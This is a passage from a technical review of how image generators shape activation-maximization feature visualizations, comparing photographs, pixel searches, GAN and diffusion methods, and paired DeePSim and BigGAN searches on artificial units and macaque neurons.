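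An earlier version of the study, *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, also reports that late layers reached higher relative activations than early and output layers in every network. In CaffeNet, this held for several generators that invert different layers, so the fc6 generator does not explain the pattern. A plausible reason is that training makes output units respond strongly to photographs of their categories, whereas photographs need not contain the combination of features that a late hidden unit responds to.

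In the convolutional layers, the comparison is slightly biased against photographs because the researchers measured the channel only at the center of the image. If a photograph has the right pattern in a corner, that pattern doesn't count toward the measured activation, while the search can place the pattern at the center.

The relative activation of 1.79 is also only a lower bound on what this generator can achieve, because the search's result depended on the starting point and the algorithm. Ten random starting points gave nearly the same final activation, with a standard deviation below 10%, but starting from photographs produced larger differences. Xiao and Kreiman used the 20 worst, 20 middling and 20 best photographs for each unit, which they converted to codes by running them through CaffeNet. Each step from worst to middling to best raised the median relative activation by about 0.35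 in the output layer and 0.24 in fc6, with no clear gain in the early layer. The gain in the output layer shrank to 0.06 per step when the researchers instead fitted the codes so that the generator's images matched the photographs pixel by pixel. Two other gradient-free algorithms also reached higher activations than the genetic algorithm in fc6 and the output layer. An early layer's failure to exceed 1 might therefore partly be a failure of the search.

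### Why a search without gradients handicaps pixels

The earlier version of the study also ran the genetic algorithm directly on pixels. This worked poorly in most of the layers tested, but it worked as well as the generators did in conv2, an early layer of CaffeNet. The experiment does not show that generated images activate deep units more strongly than pixel-space optima do.

A gradient-free search is harder in pixel space because it has more values to adjust. The fc6 code has 4,096 numbers, while CaffeNet's input has 227 × 227 pixels with three color values each, or 154,587 numbers. Without gradients, the search has to try changes more or less at random and see which ones help. In N dimensions, the part of a small random step that points in the best direction is typically only 1/√N of the step's length. That is 1/64 for the code and about 1/393 for the pixels, so a random step in pixel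 space achieves about one-sixth as large a share of the gain available in its space as a random step in the code does. Random pixel changes also look like static, which has little effect on a deep unit, whereas a random change to the code alters shapes and colors across the image.

The same arithmetic may explain the tie in conv2. Only a patch of 51 × 51 pixels affects a unit in that layer. The patch contains 7,803 color values, so the pixel search effectively has less than twice as many numbers to adjust as the code search.

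Backpropagation removes this handicap because a single calculation gives the best direction for all 154,587 pixel values at once, which is how a pixel search finds the colored noise that CaffeNet classifies as a bell pepper. The gradient-free comparison therefore shows that a generator makes a search without gradients much more efficient, which matters for experiments on living neurons. Measuring how much activation is lost by using a generator requires searches that use gradients.

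### Searches that use gradients

Augustin and colleagues used gradients to guide a diffusion model and compared, on the same hidden units, the resulting images with photographs and with images generated from text prompts alone. For each unit, they took the five training photographs that activate it most and had a vision-language model list the objects in them. They then used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate eight pictures of each object from a prompt such as "a photograph of a" followed by the object's name. The object whose pictures activated the unit most on average supplied the starting text for the gradient-based search.

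The finished images activated the units more strongly than any training photograph did, but images generated from the plain prompts sometimes produced much weaker activations. For two units of an SE-ResNet, a variant of ResNet, the best object on the list was "water". Images generated from that prompt produced only low activations, while the search found images that activated both units strongly. This suggests that the units respond to a particular appearance that the word "water" does not specify. The units reported are examples, not a random sample, and the researchers did not run a pixel search for comparison. They also started each search from objects in the top photographs, and they say they aim to show one concept per unit, not every concept it responds to.

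Zhou and colleagues give a mathematical reason why text alone may be too restrictive. Recall that q*(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(β·s(x)) is the collection of images that reaches an average activation m while staying as close as possible to natural images p. For any other collection q whose average activation is at least m,

KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q*‖p) + KL(q‖q*)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To see why, write log(q*/p) = β·s − log Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Averaging over q gives KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q*) + β·(average of s under q) − log Z. For q* itself, the divergence is β·m − log Z. Since the average of s under q is at least m, the inequality follows.

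In a text-only search, q must be one of the collections that some prompt can produce. If none of them is close to q*, the last term is large, and the images have to depart further from natural images to reach the same activation. If that departure is limited, the activation will be lower. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why prompt-based methods can work for output categories, which usually have names, and fail for hidden features, which often lack them.

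A comparison of prompts in *DEXTER* (2025) fits this account, although it concerns output categories. For each of 30 ImageNet categories, *DEXTER* generated 100 images per type of prompt and measured the classifier's response for the target category. Earlier annotators had judged the features for half of the categories to be part of the object ("core") and those for the other half to be things that tend to accompany it ("spurious"). The scores appear to reflect the percentage of images that activated the category.

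| Prompt | Core categories | Spurious categories |
|---|---|---|
| Category name only | 86.4 | 43.1 |
| Description written by ChatGPT | 78.5 | 41.2 |
| *DEXTER*'s optimized words | 87.9 | 63.0 |

Optimizing the words of the prompt made almost no difference for categories whose name already describes what the classifier uses, but it added about 20 points for those where the classifier relies on something else (the spurious group). Scores varied widely between categories, with standard deviations of more than 30 points in the spurious group. Still, the pattern suggests that a gap between the scores for a plain prompt and an optimized one can reveal that a unit responds to something its name leaves out. *DEXTER* did not compare these scores with those for photographs or images from a pixel search.

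A 2026 experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes closer to comparing all of these on the same units. They studied 100 randomly chosen, highly active features learned from a middle layer of DINOv3, a recent general-purpose vision network. They compared their own diffusion method, *Diffexplainer*, with MACO, which has no trained generator. MACO keeps the strength of each frequency in the image at a level typical of photographs and adjusts only how the frequencies line up. The table also gives image-quality scores from an automatic measure called QualiCLIP.

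| Method | Mean activation | Image quality |
|---|---|---|
| MACO (no trained generator) | 16.51 | 0.42 |
| *Diffexplainer* (diffusion, text only) | 15.34 | 0.33 |
| Zhou and colleagues' method (diffusion) | 16.20 | 0.58 |

The researchers tuned every method to reach about the same activation as the feature's four best photographs, so that they could compare the images' quality fairly. The 2% gap in the first column between the new diffusion method and the stronger search without a generator therefore doesn't show which can activate a feature more strongly. The order also changes from one feature to another. For one that seems to respond to wing-like shapes, *Diffexplainer* reached 16.53 and MACO 14.65, while for another *Diffexplainer* reached 14.66 and MACO 16.58. The experiment does show that a diffusion search can reach roughly the level of the best photographs on hidden features of a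 modern network. It doesn't show how much higher each method could have gone, which one would need to know to judge what the generator excludes.

### What it means to beat every photograph

An image with a relative activation above 1 proves that the photo collection lacks something the unit responds to. How surprising this is depends on the collection's size. Xiao and Kreiman found that the highest activation in a random sample grows roughly with the logarithm of the sample's size. For the goldfish unit, going from 10,000 photographs to 1.43 million raised the highest activation by 9.88, or about 4.6 for each tenfold increase. At that rate, the collection would have to be about ten million times larger, with more than ten trillion photographs, to match the generated image's activation. This is a crude estimate from two points for a single unit, but it suggests that the generated image is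 not just a very good goldfish photograph that ImageNet lacks.

The search can produce images that activate a unit more strongly than photographs do by exaggerating colors, repeating a part or removing whatever lowers the activation. The photograph that most strongly activates CaffeNet's loudspeaker unit shows a loudspeaker. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* describes the generated image for that unit as reminiscent of loudspeakers but not a realistic object. So even with a generator, a high activation may come from an image unlike any input the unit receives in practice.

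A high activation also doesn't show that the unit uses everything visible in the image, as the lawn under the lawn mower illustrated. Zhou and colleagues gave their search a second goal, matching a fixed text description as judged by CLIP. Across four images, the match with the text rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the subject changed considerably, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Someone who saw only the last image and its high activation might well mistake the content added by the text for the feature's meaning. A generator prior could similarly add content that nobody specified in a text prompt.

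Even content that raises a unit's activation may not be what normally activates it. Augustin and colleagues started from photographs and used a search designed to keep the main object while changing the background to raise or lower a unit's activation. They then computed a heat map of the regions that activated the unit. They tested four units that earlier researchers had classed as responding to the object and four classed as responding to its surroundings. More of the heat map lay outside the object for the second group. However, they note that their procedure increases this share for both kinds of unit, because the search is meant to create a background that excites the unit. The search may therefore produce such a background even if the unit rarely responds to backgrounds in ordinary photographs.

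Xiao and Kreiman say that the best stimulus in their results reflects the features a neuron is tuned to, the changes it tolerates and the influence of context, but does not separate them. They suggest also looking at the other images from the search, since the 10,000 images cover a wide range of activations. A researcher could compare two of these images that differ in one visible respect and check whether their activations also differ.

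### What it means to fall short of a pixel-space optimum

Suppose a unit's activation is 10 for the best photograph, 12 for the best generated image, and 30 for an image found by gradient search over pixels. The generated image is a super stimulus, but it produces less than half the activation the unit can reach.

Generated images may activate a unit less because the search stopped too early, rather than because the generator can't draw a better image. In *DEXTER*, adding a second training signal to the word search raised the mean score from 11.8 to 75.4 with the same diffusion model and classifier. A researcher who had tried only the weaker version could have concluded that the diffusion model was unable to draw images that score highly. One way to check is to fit a code so that the generator reproduces the pixel-space optimum as closely as possible, as Xiao and Kreiman did with photographs,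 and measure the activation of the copy. If it is 28, the generator could draw the image and the search failed to find it, but if it is 9, the copy has lost whatever activated the unit.

In the second case, slightly blurring the pixel-space optimum can help show what the generator left out. If the activation is still 28 after the blur, the unit probably responds to some larger structure that the generator cannot draw, such as the tiling of wheel rims in the earlier example. Using the generator would then hide structure that a person could otherwise see. If the activation falls to 9, the excess came from fine detail, perhaps an adversarial pattern like the one that makes the network classify a school bus as an ostrich. Many researchers consider it an advantage that a generator leaves out such patterns.

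In *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (2023), Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues compared gradient searches with and without a diffusion model. They used networks trained to predict how neurons in V4, a middle stage of the macaque visual system, respond to images, and randomly chose 90 neurons that two different network designs both predicted reasonably well. They generated images with one group of five networks, then measured the predicted responses in a separately trained group of either the same design or the other one. When the design changed, the diffusion images kept more of their effect than the pixel-search images, so part of what a pixel search gains seems to depend on the peculiarities of one network. Diffusion images made to look natural excited the model neurons about as much as a selection of highly activating natural images did, so realistic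 generated images may have little or no advantage over photographs.

These researchers use the network as a stand-in for a neuron, so they treat a pattern that excites only the network as an error. For someone who wants to understand the network itself, such a pattern is part of the unit's selectivity. If fine speckle raises a unit's activation from 12 to 30, the unit responds to speckle, whether or not a second network does. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues themselves cite Engstrom and colleagues' warning that added priors can obscure a model's biases.

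When a generator leaves out a pattern that activates a unit, the importance of the omission depends on the photographs the network will process. If the pattern never occurs in them, a description of the unit's everyday behavior can leave it out, but an assessment of how an attacker could manipulate the unit should still include it. Ilyas and colleagues found that patterns too faint for people to notice can carry real information about an image's category, so checking whether the pattern matters requires removing it from a set of ordinary photographs and measuring how much the unit's activation changes. A substantial change would mean that the generated images omit something the unit regularly responds to.

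## What can a generator not show because of the images it was trained on?

A generator learns from one collection of images, so its visualizations may leave out things that were missing or rare in that collection. If an image is one the generator can draw but rarely does, its log p is low but finite, and a larger β or a better search may still bring it out. An image the generator cannot draw at all has a log p of minus infinity, and only a different generator can show it.

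### Images a generator cannot draw

The range of a generator is the set of all images it can produce. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) looked for things outside the range of GANs trained on photographs of churches or bedrooms. It compared 10,000 generated images with 10,000 photographs, using a segmentation network to label each pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. The church generator produced too few people, cars and fences, although its training photographs contained all three.

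The researchers then took photographs with people or fences in them and searched for the closest image the generator could make. Searching the generator's whole input space tends to get stuck, so they searched the inputs of its later layers instead. The later layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, so an object they cannot produce is also outside the whole generator's range. The method reproduced the generator's own images almost perfectly, which suggests that the search works. For the photographs, it returned scenes without the person or the fence, and with no blur or distortion to show that anything was missing.

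Bau and colleagues' result suggests how a feature visualization could miss part of what a unit responds to, though they did not make feature visualizations themselves. If a unit responded to people standing in front of churches, a search through this generator might return a clear picture of a church with no people.

The training photographs explain only part of these omissions. Three GANs trained on the same bedroom photographs differed greatly in how well they matched the real mix of objects. On the researchers' distance measure, where lower is better, WGAN-GP scored 428.4, Progressive GAN 85.2 and StyleGAN 22.6. Even StyleGAN generated too few doors, wardrobes and people.

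*Invertible generative models for inverse problems* (2019) calls this kind of failure representation error and attributes it to both the design and the training of GANs. The error can occur even for images like those in the training set. It can be large for images unlike them, partly because the discriminator penalizes the generator for drawing anything that departs from the training set. The paper proposes invertible generators, which have a code for every image. No image then has a log p of minus infinity, but the training images still determine which images are probable. An invertible generator can also produce the speckle that generators normally keep out, so a search with a large β could presumably find it again.

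### Images a generator can draw but rarely does

BigGAN generates an image from 140 random numbers and a class embedding, a list of 128 numbers that represents the category. For about 50 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, its images vary much less than those for other categories, and for window screens they are unrecognizable patterns. In *A cost-effective method for improving and re-purposing large, pre-trained GANs*, Li, Mai and colleagues (2019) showed that BigGAN can generate varied, recognizable window screens if the embedding is changed. They left the generator unchanged and searched for a new embedding whose images a classifier would recognize as window screens, whatever the random numbers. The accuracy of a separate classifier rose from 0.56 on the original images to 0.70 on the new ones.

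They also tried 50 randomly chosen categories from Places365, a collection of scene photographs that BigGAN was not trained on. For hotel rooms, the nearest ImageNet category was "quilt", which produced mostly images of beds and blankets. The optimized embedding produced images of bedrooms with lamps and windows.

| Images for the 50 scene categories | Accuracy of a scene classifier | Distance from real photographs (FID, lower is better) |
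|---|---|---|
| Nearest ImageNet category | 0.17 | 53.15 |
| Optimized embedding | 0.49 | 41.25 |

The accuracy figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the same ResNet-18, trained on Places365, both guided the search and scored the results. It still failed to recognize the intended scene in about half of the images.

These results depend on which inputs the search can change. The BigGAN search for images that excite human brain regions fixes the category and then adjusts only the random numbers, so it could not have found the new window screens. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a new embedding changed a daisy's background from green grass to brown soil without changing the flower's pose. A search limited to the original embedding would probably have kept producing grass, and a reader might have wrongly concluded that the daisy unit needs grass.

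Lee et al. (2025), in *Diverse Rare Sample Generation with Pretrained GANs*, used gradients to search the codes of several GANs for images that are rare and different from one another, and found them without retraining the GANs.

The 2016 method also tends to produce images that resemble one another. In the *Plug & Play* paper, Nguyen and colleagues describe its images of the cardoon, a thistle-like plant, as close-ups of a single plant on a green background, even when the search starts from different random codes. Real cardoon photographs vary more. But the photographs that most activate the cardoon unit look much like the generated close-ups, so the lack of variety comes at least partly from maximizing the activation and is poor evidence that the generator can produce nothing else.

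### Networks trained on other images

In their 2016 paper, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a generator trained on ImageNet would also work for networks trained on something else. They again judged the results by eye. The table lists these tests alongside those on networks of other designs.

| Target units | Target's training images | Target's design | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output units of a scene network | 2.5 million photographs of 205 kinds of places | Nearly the same as CaffeNet | Good |
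| Output units of an action network | Frames from 13,320 videos of 101 human actions | Heavily modified CaffeNet | Decent, but less sharp |
| Output units of GoogLeNet | ImageNet | Different, 22 layers | Worse than for CaffeNet |
| Output units of ResNet | ImageNet | Still more different, 50 layers | Worse than for GoogLeNet |
| Hidden units of CaffeNet | ImageNet | The same | Mostly realistic, but poor faces |

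Only the scene test changes the training images while keeping the network's design nearly constant, and it gave good images. The tests on GoogLeNet and ResNet change the design but not the training images, and quality fell. The action test changes both, and its images were blurrier. Nguyen and colleagues offer both changes as explanations, since the network's design differs from CaffeNet's, and ImageNet photographs center on objects while the videos center on people doing things. Because a change of design was enough to lower quality for GoogLeNet and ResNet, the action result is weak evidence that the training images caused the blur.

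A property of the target network can easily be mistaken for a limit of the generator. When the researchers generated whole videos of 160 frames for the action network, the videos jumped abruptly from frame to frame. Shuffling the frames of a real video hardly changed the network's classification, so nothing in the network's response favored smooth videos. Without that test, the jumps would seem to come from the generator's training on still photographs.

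The units that gave poor faces belonged to a network with CaffeNet's design, trained on ImageNet, so a difference in training images or design cannot explain the result. The method also drew animal faces badly, even though ImageNet has many images of dogs and other animals. The generator may lose facial detail because it works from the fc6 code, or the search may fail to find codes that give good faces. The often-repeated point that an ImageNet generator draws faces badly therefore does not show that ImageNet lacks the images needed to draw them well.

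*Diffexplainer* goes further and concludes from the realistic look of the 2016 images that the method can produce only images from the distribution its generator was trained on. As an example, it contrasts the 2016 images with its own image for the ostrich category, which emphasizes the legs. But the 2016 generator has a wider range than this suggests. It produced cut-up and recolored objects for the networks trained on altered photographs, and Xiao and Kreiman used it to approximate arbitrary target images. They also built an artificial unit that responded to a horizontal pattern in the middle of the image and a vertical one around it. The search found this arrangement, even though it is not typical of ImageNet photographs.

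### Exchanging the generator's training images

Xiao and Kreiman separated the effect of training images from that of architecture more cleanly than the 2016 tests did, by using two generators with the same architecture, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places365. They searched with each generator for images that activate units in CaffeNet and in its scene-trained counterpart, PlacesCNN. Both generators worked about equally well on both networks. If training images strongly limited the activation a search can reach, each generator should have done clearly better on the network trained on similar photographs.

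The exchange also changed the generators' codes, because the Places365 version uses the features of a scene classifier. This makes the result more convincing, because neither the photographs the generator was trained on nor its code had to match the target. In the earlier version of the study, *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, generators based on several of CaffeNet's layers also reached similar activations. The one based on the output layer did somewhat worse, perhaps because its code is too closely tied to the 1,000 categories to describe images in general.

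There are two reasons for caution. ImageNet and Places365 overlap heavily, since photographs of objects have backgrounds and photographs of scenes contain objects. The gradient-free search may also have failed to find the best images either generator could produce, which would hide a difference between them.

More importantly, images that show different things can produce similar activations. Suppose a unit's activation is 5 times the amount of curved metal in an image plus 5 times the amount of wire mesh. An image with 8 parts metal and 2 parts mesh gives 50, and so does one with 2 parts metal and 8 parts mesh. A generator trained on cars might produce the metal-heavy image, and one trained on fences might produce the mesh-heavy one. Each image would show about half of what drives the unit, and we could not tell this from the activations.

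This ambiguity arises even with a single generator. When Xiao and Kreiman started searches from different random codes, the resulting images differed in their details but produced similar activations. They then blended the codes of two such images. In the late and output layers of CaffeNet, the halfway image activated the unit less than either original, but more than most ImageNet photographs. The images that strongly activate such a unit may therefore form separate groups, or a single curved group, in the space of codes. In either case, the activation alone is not enough to identify which image the search found, so the exchange leaves open whether an ImageNet generator reveals the same features of a scene network as a scene generator would.

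### Removing the target category

One could test what a classifier has learned about zebras by training the generator on images without any zebras. If the generator still produced zebras, the information about them would have to come from the classifier. *An Adversarial Framework for Generating Unseen Images by Activation Maximization* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) presents a method based on this idea, called ProbeGAN.

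Most earlier methods fail such a test. They search the random input or style settings of a GAN that has already been trained. When the GAN's training images include none of the target category, these methods tend to produce whichever category from those images activates the target unit most. For the zebra unit, that might be a realistic horse, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the unit detects horses. Comparing how strongly the generated picture and real zebra photographs activate the unit could expose the mistake.

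ProbeGAN instead trains a new generator with the classifier taking part in the training. With zebras as the target, it works as follows.

1. The researchers remove all zebra images from the generator's training set. The classifier, which has already learned to recognize zebras, stays as it is.
2. The new generator receives a category as input, and zebra is one of the options.
3. One discriminator handles the categories that remain in the training set, and pushes the generator to draw each of them as it appears in real images.
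4. Another discriminator covers all categories, including zebras, but receives no category label. It can therefore push a generated zebra toward looking natural without any information about what a zebra looks like.
5. The training objective also rewards a high activation of the zebra unit, so the classifier has to supply whatever distinguishes a zebra from the animals in the training set.

Zhang and colleagues found that ProbeGAN produced much higher-quality images of categories missing from its training images than the methods they compared it with. This shows that a classifier can hold enough information about a category to guide a generator to images of it, even if the generator was never trained on that category. A realistic zebra from an ordinary generator is weaker evidence of this, because the generator's training images may have included hundreds of zebras.

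However, some parts of such an image could come from the remaining training images, including a horse's body, a tiger's stripes and the savanna grass. The classifier would then determine which elements appear and how they are combined, but the grass could still be invented structure. The removal also has to be thorough, because removing only one of two near-duplicate categories, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", would leave the generator with plenty of examples.

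An ordinary search can probably reach a new category when that category is a rearrangement of familiar things, and is more likely to fall back on a familiar category when the target has a part or texture that the generator never learned. This could explain why Li and colleagues obtained hotel rooms from an ordinary BigGAN, a result that seems to conflict with ProbeGAN's starting point. Hotel rooms consist of beds, lamps and windows, all of which ImageNet contains.

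The method would be harder to apply to hidden units, which have no category to remove. For each unit, researchers would have to find and remove every training image that strongly activates it, then train a new generator.

*Generator Born from Classifier* (2023) goes further and derives a generator from a trained classifier without using any images. The content of the generator's pictures therefore can't come from its training set, but the generator also lacks the training on real photographs that made generated visualizations readable. Its architecture and training procedure could still favor some images over others.

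### Concepts that diffusion models draw too rarely or too often

Modern diffusion models train on billions of captioned images from the web, so few everyday things are missing from their training data. But the models may still draw some everyday things less often than they should. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) measured this for Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a web collection used to train all four models, and had each model draw an image from every caption.

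To compare the real and generated images, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each image by a few active entries from a long list of learned concepts. Their list had 32,000 entries. For concept k, they calculated

δ(k) = σ(average strength of k in generated images − average strength of k in real images)

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) converts any difference d to a number between 0 and 1. A value of 0.5 means that the concept is equally strong in both sets. The researchers call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1, which corresponds to a difference below about −2.2, and exaggerated if δ is above 0.9.

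Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, while exaggerated ones included wood textures in the background, palm trees and dark shadows under animals. In all four models, the distribution of differences had a longer tail toward suppression. Concepts that are rare in real images tended to show larger differences.

Some gaps were specific to one model. Kandinsky omitted a pan that the other three models generated. Across all concepts, the values for Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated strongly with those for version 2.1 (r = 0.82), but much less with those for PixArt (0.41) and Kandinsky (0.46). A second generator from the same family would therefore repeat many of the first one's omissions.

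These figures describe what the models draw from ordinary captions. They do not show that a model cannot draw a DVD disc, and an optimized input might produce one, as it did with BigGAN's window screens. Some large differences also came from vague captions, and the method can detect only concepts that the autoencoder and the vision network beneath it represent well. The four models are several years old, so newer ones may have different gaps. Further training can also change a model's gaps. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained further on human preferences matched the concepts in the real images more closely than the original did.

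Bohacek and colleagues did not test feature visualization, so any effect on it is an inference. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 for a DVD disc and 6 for a dinner plate. If both had a log p of −12, the search would favor the disc at any positive β. If the generator suppresses discs and their log p is −20, the scores are −20 + 10β for the disc and −12 + 6β for the plate. The search then favors the plate whenever β is below 2, and the unit would look like a detector of round tableware. Units that respond to rare things would be most at risk of being misread this way, and these may be the units whose function a researcher cannot guess in advance.

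Exaggerated concepts could cause the opposite error. A diffusion model that generates wooden backgrounds too often might put a wooden table under a spoon even if the unit ignores the table. But the unit may also respond to the table, since the CLIP classifier that Augustin and colleagues tested misclassified a spoon on a wooden table as a wooden spoon. A researcher can therefore use a list of exaggerated concepts only to decide which parts of a visualization to check first.

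### Satellite and medical images

ImageNet and Places365 are collections of everyday photographs. A network trained on satellite images or medical scans would be a much harder test for a generator trained on such photographs, because the network's units may respond to patterns that rarely appear in them.

*Leveraging Activation Maximization and Generative Adversarial Training to Recognize and Explain Patterns* (2023) applies activation maximization to satellite images, using generators trained for that purpose. It first trains a classifier to recognize natural areas, then trains two generators to modify an existing satellite image, one to raise the classifier's score and the other to lower it. Both generators learn to reproduce their input before the classifier's score is added to their training. Comparing the two results helps show which patterns affect the score, because whatever looks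 the same in both versions cannot explain the difference in score. Because the method avoids the mismatch between photographs and satellite images, it does not measure what an ordinary photograph generator would have missed.

No published study appears to have measured this for medical networks either. A direct test would use two generators with the same architecture, one trained on photographs and the other on scans. It would run the same search on the same units with each generator and compare the results with the scans that activate those units most. If only the photograph generator's results fell far short of those scans, its training images would be the likely reason.

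A generator trained on scans would bring back the problem that ProbeGAN addresses. If its training scans include tumors, it can draw a convincing tumor with little information from the classifier. Suppose most of the tumor scans come from one hospital, and the classifier has learned to recognize them by a marking that the hospital's scanner leaves on its images. The search might then return a scan with both the marking and a realistic tumor, and a doctor would probably notice the tumor.

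## Does the same unit yield the same feature through different generators?

Every generator favors some images over others, so none gives a neutral picture of a unit. But a researcher can run the search for one unit through two generators with different biases and compare the results. If a wheel appears in both images and grass in only one, the wheel is more likely than the grass to come from the unit.

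### What agreement and disagreement are worth

How strongly agreement between two generators shows that a unit responds to something depends on how often each generator draws it regardless of the unit. Suppose one generator puts grass in 60% of its pictures of machines, and another, trained mostly on indoor photographs, does so in 5%. If the lawn mower unit does not respond to grass and the two searches are independent, both images will show grass 3% of the time (0.60 × 0.05), so grass in both would be good evidence that the unit responds to it. If both generators put grass in 60% of their pictures, irrelevant grass would appear in both images 36% of the time, and the agreement would be weak evidence. Two generators trained on the same photographs may well draw the same content at similarly high rates.

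When two generators produce different features for the same unit, both can show real causes of its response, as in the earlier example of curved metal and wire mesh. It is also possible that one search failed, or that one generator cannot draw what the other shows. Disagreement therefore does not prove that a generator added content that the unit does not respond to, and suspect content still needs to be tested by editing the image.

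The comparison also needs a baseline, because even images generated for unrelated units have things in common. Many show a single object in the middle, for example. Images of the same unit from two generators should resemble each other more than images of different units do.

### DeePSim and BigGAN

In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, Wang and Ponce (2026) made this comparison for artificial units and for cells in the monkey brain. They measured how far each generator's images are from ImageNet photographs using FID, where a lower score means closer.

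| Images | FID from ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|
| BigGAN, ordinary category codes | 10 |
| THINGS, a collection of object photographs | 21.8 |
| COCO, a collection of everyday scenes | 43.6 |
| BigGAN, random category codes | 44 |
| DeePSim, random codes | 197 |
| White noise | 416 |

BigGAN's ordinary images are closer to ImageNet than two other collections of real photographs are. An object detector rarely found an object in DeePSim's images.

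The generators' ranking reversed when the researchers tested how well each could reproduce a given picture. They took 101 photographs from another collection and used gradients to adjust each generator's code to match each photograph pixel by pixel. The median correlation between original and copy was 0.89 for DeePSim and 0.60 for BigGAN. BigGAN often got the overall colors right but placed a single human-like figure in the center, whatever the photograph showed. BigGAN therefore added more content of its own, even though its images were more realistic.

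### Activations in artificial networks

Wang and Ponce ran 97,730 gradient searches on units of two ResNet-50 networks, one ordinary and one robustly trained. The median activation was 5.22 with DeePSim and 1.12 with BigGAN. DeePSim reached higher activations in both networks, in every layer tested and with every search setting. They then repeated the comparison without gradients, using 50 units from each major layer of these two networks and two of another design. DeePSim again reached higher activations throughout, although the gap was smaller near the output.

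They attribute this to image classifiers' known tendency to rely on texture. But DeePSim might also be easier to steer toward whatever a unit responds to most strongly. Wang and Ponce reject this explanation for their monkey results because, if it were true, DeePSim should have won in every brain area, and it did not. DeePSim did win in every layer of the artificial networks, so the explanation can't be ruled out there on the same grounds.

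A simulation in the same paper shows how much steering can matter. The researchers put an invertible network between the search and a function with a known maximum of 1.0. Because the network is invertible, some code always gives exactly 1.0. Yet the deeper they made the network, the lower the score the searches reached, whether or not they used gradients. A low activation from BigGAN may likewise reflect a failed search.

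One way to check whether a search reached a peak is to change the final code slightly in many directions. Near a peak, the response falls on both sides, while on a slope it keeps rising on one side. Wang and Ponce did this with BigGAN and living neurons, counting only directions in which the response clearly changed. After searches that had strongly raised the firing rate, 52% of the response curves had a peak and 12% rose or fell steadily. After weaker searches, 25% had a peak and 36% rose or fell steadily.

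The large activation gap in artificial networks makes it hard to compare the content of the images. Suppose the DeePSim search for one unit produces a patch of fur with an activation of 5, and the BigGAN search produces a whole dog with an activation of 1. The fur image lacks the dog's legs and face, but the dog image activates the unit so weakly that it is little evidence of what the unit responds to. The comparison is more informative when both images activate the unit about equally.

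### Paired searches in the monkey brain

Searches with two different generators did reach equal activations in part of the monkey brain. Wang and Ponce recorded from two macaques in V1 (the first visual area of the cortex), V4 (a middle stage) and the posterior inferotemporal cortex (a later stage involved in recognizing objects). In each session they chose one recording site, usually a small group of cells, and used its firing rate to guide a DeePSim search and a BigGAN search at the same time. They counted a search as successful if the firing rate rose clearly above its starting level.

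| Area | Successful DeePSim searches | Successful BigGAN searches |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

Where both searches succeeded, V4 sites still responded more to the DeePSim images (0.90 of the site's highest average response, against 0.78 for BigGAN). Inferotemporal sites responded equally to both (0.82). John (2026), in *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons "Want"*, reports that Wang compares a mismatched neuron and generator to a patron who wants a photorealistic painting and an artist whose style is too abstract.

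The V1 result suggests that using a realistic generator alone can mislead researchers. All ten BigGAN searches failed in V1, but BigGAN tends to draw an object whether or not a search succeeds, so the final picture could look meaningful even though the cells had done little to shape it.

The two images for an inferotemporal site usually looked different as a whole but shared a local motif, like the curved edge in the earlier bird example. At another site, the BigGAN search produced a dark, rounded object with an orange-red center. The DeePSim search produced a jumble of colors with a similar orange-red patch in the same place, and the site responded equally to both images. This suggests that the site was responding to the patch rather than the object around it, though nobody confirmed this by removing the patch.

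Responses with the same average can also differ over time. In the inferotemporal cortex, the DeePSim images produced the stronger response between 50 and 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and the BigGAN images produced the stronger response from 110 milliseconds on. Pairs of images whose responses had similar time courses also looked more alike, but the difference in their average firing rates did not predict how alike they looked. An ordinary artificial unit responds with a single number and has no time course, so researchers lack this extra clue about whether two images activate it for the same reason.

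### How similar the paired images are

Striking examples are easy to find among 154 sessions, so the average matters more. Wang and Ponce compared the images using the internal features of a ResNet-50. The average similarity between a DeePSim image and a BigGAN image was 0.414 for pairs from the same site and 0.397 for pairs from different sites.

This difference of 0.017 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009), but it is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.08. If the similarities are normally distributed, a random same-site pair is more similar than a random different-site pair only about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. The overall similarity between two images, one from each generator, is therefore almost no help in judging whether they belong to the same site.

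The average probably understates how much the images have in common. It includes sessions in which one or both searches failed, so the site had little influence on the result. It also compares whole images, so a small patch that they share has little effect on it. The researchers therefore mapped which parts of the images best predicted each site's response. The maps from the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 for the same site and 0.004 for different sites.

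That difference is clearer, but it concerns location. A site that responds mainly to one part of the picture could produce it regardless of which feature the site prefers. When the researchers compared which image features predicted the response within the most predictive region, the median correlation was only 0.034 for the same site, compared with 0.003 for different sites. The evidence for shared content is consistent in direction but weak.

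They also measured similarity for hidden units of four artificial networks, running ten searches per unit with each generator. Images of the same unit from the same generator were the most alike, followed by images of the same unit from different generators, then images of different units from different generators. Both the unit and the generator therefore affect the image. The order of similarity was the same in all four networks, and the differences were larger in deeper layers.

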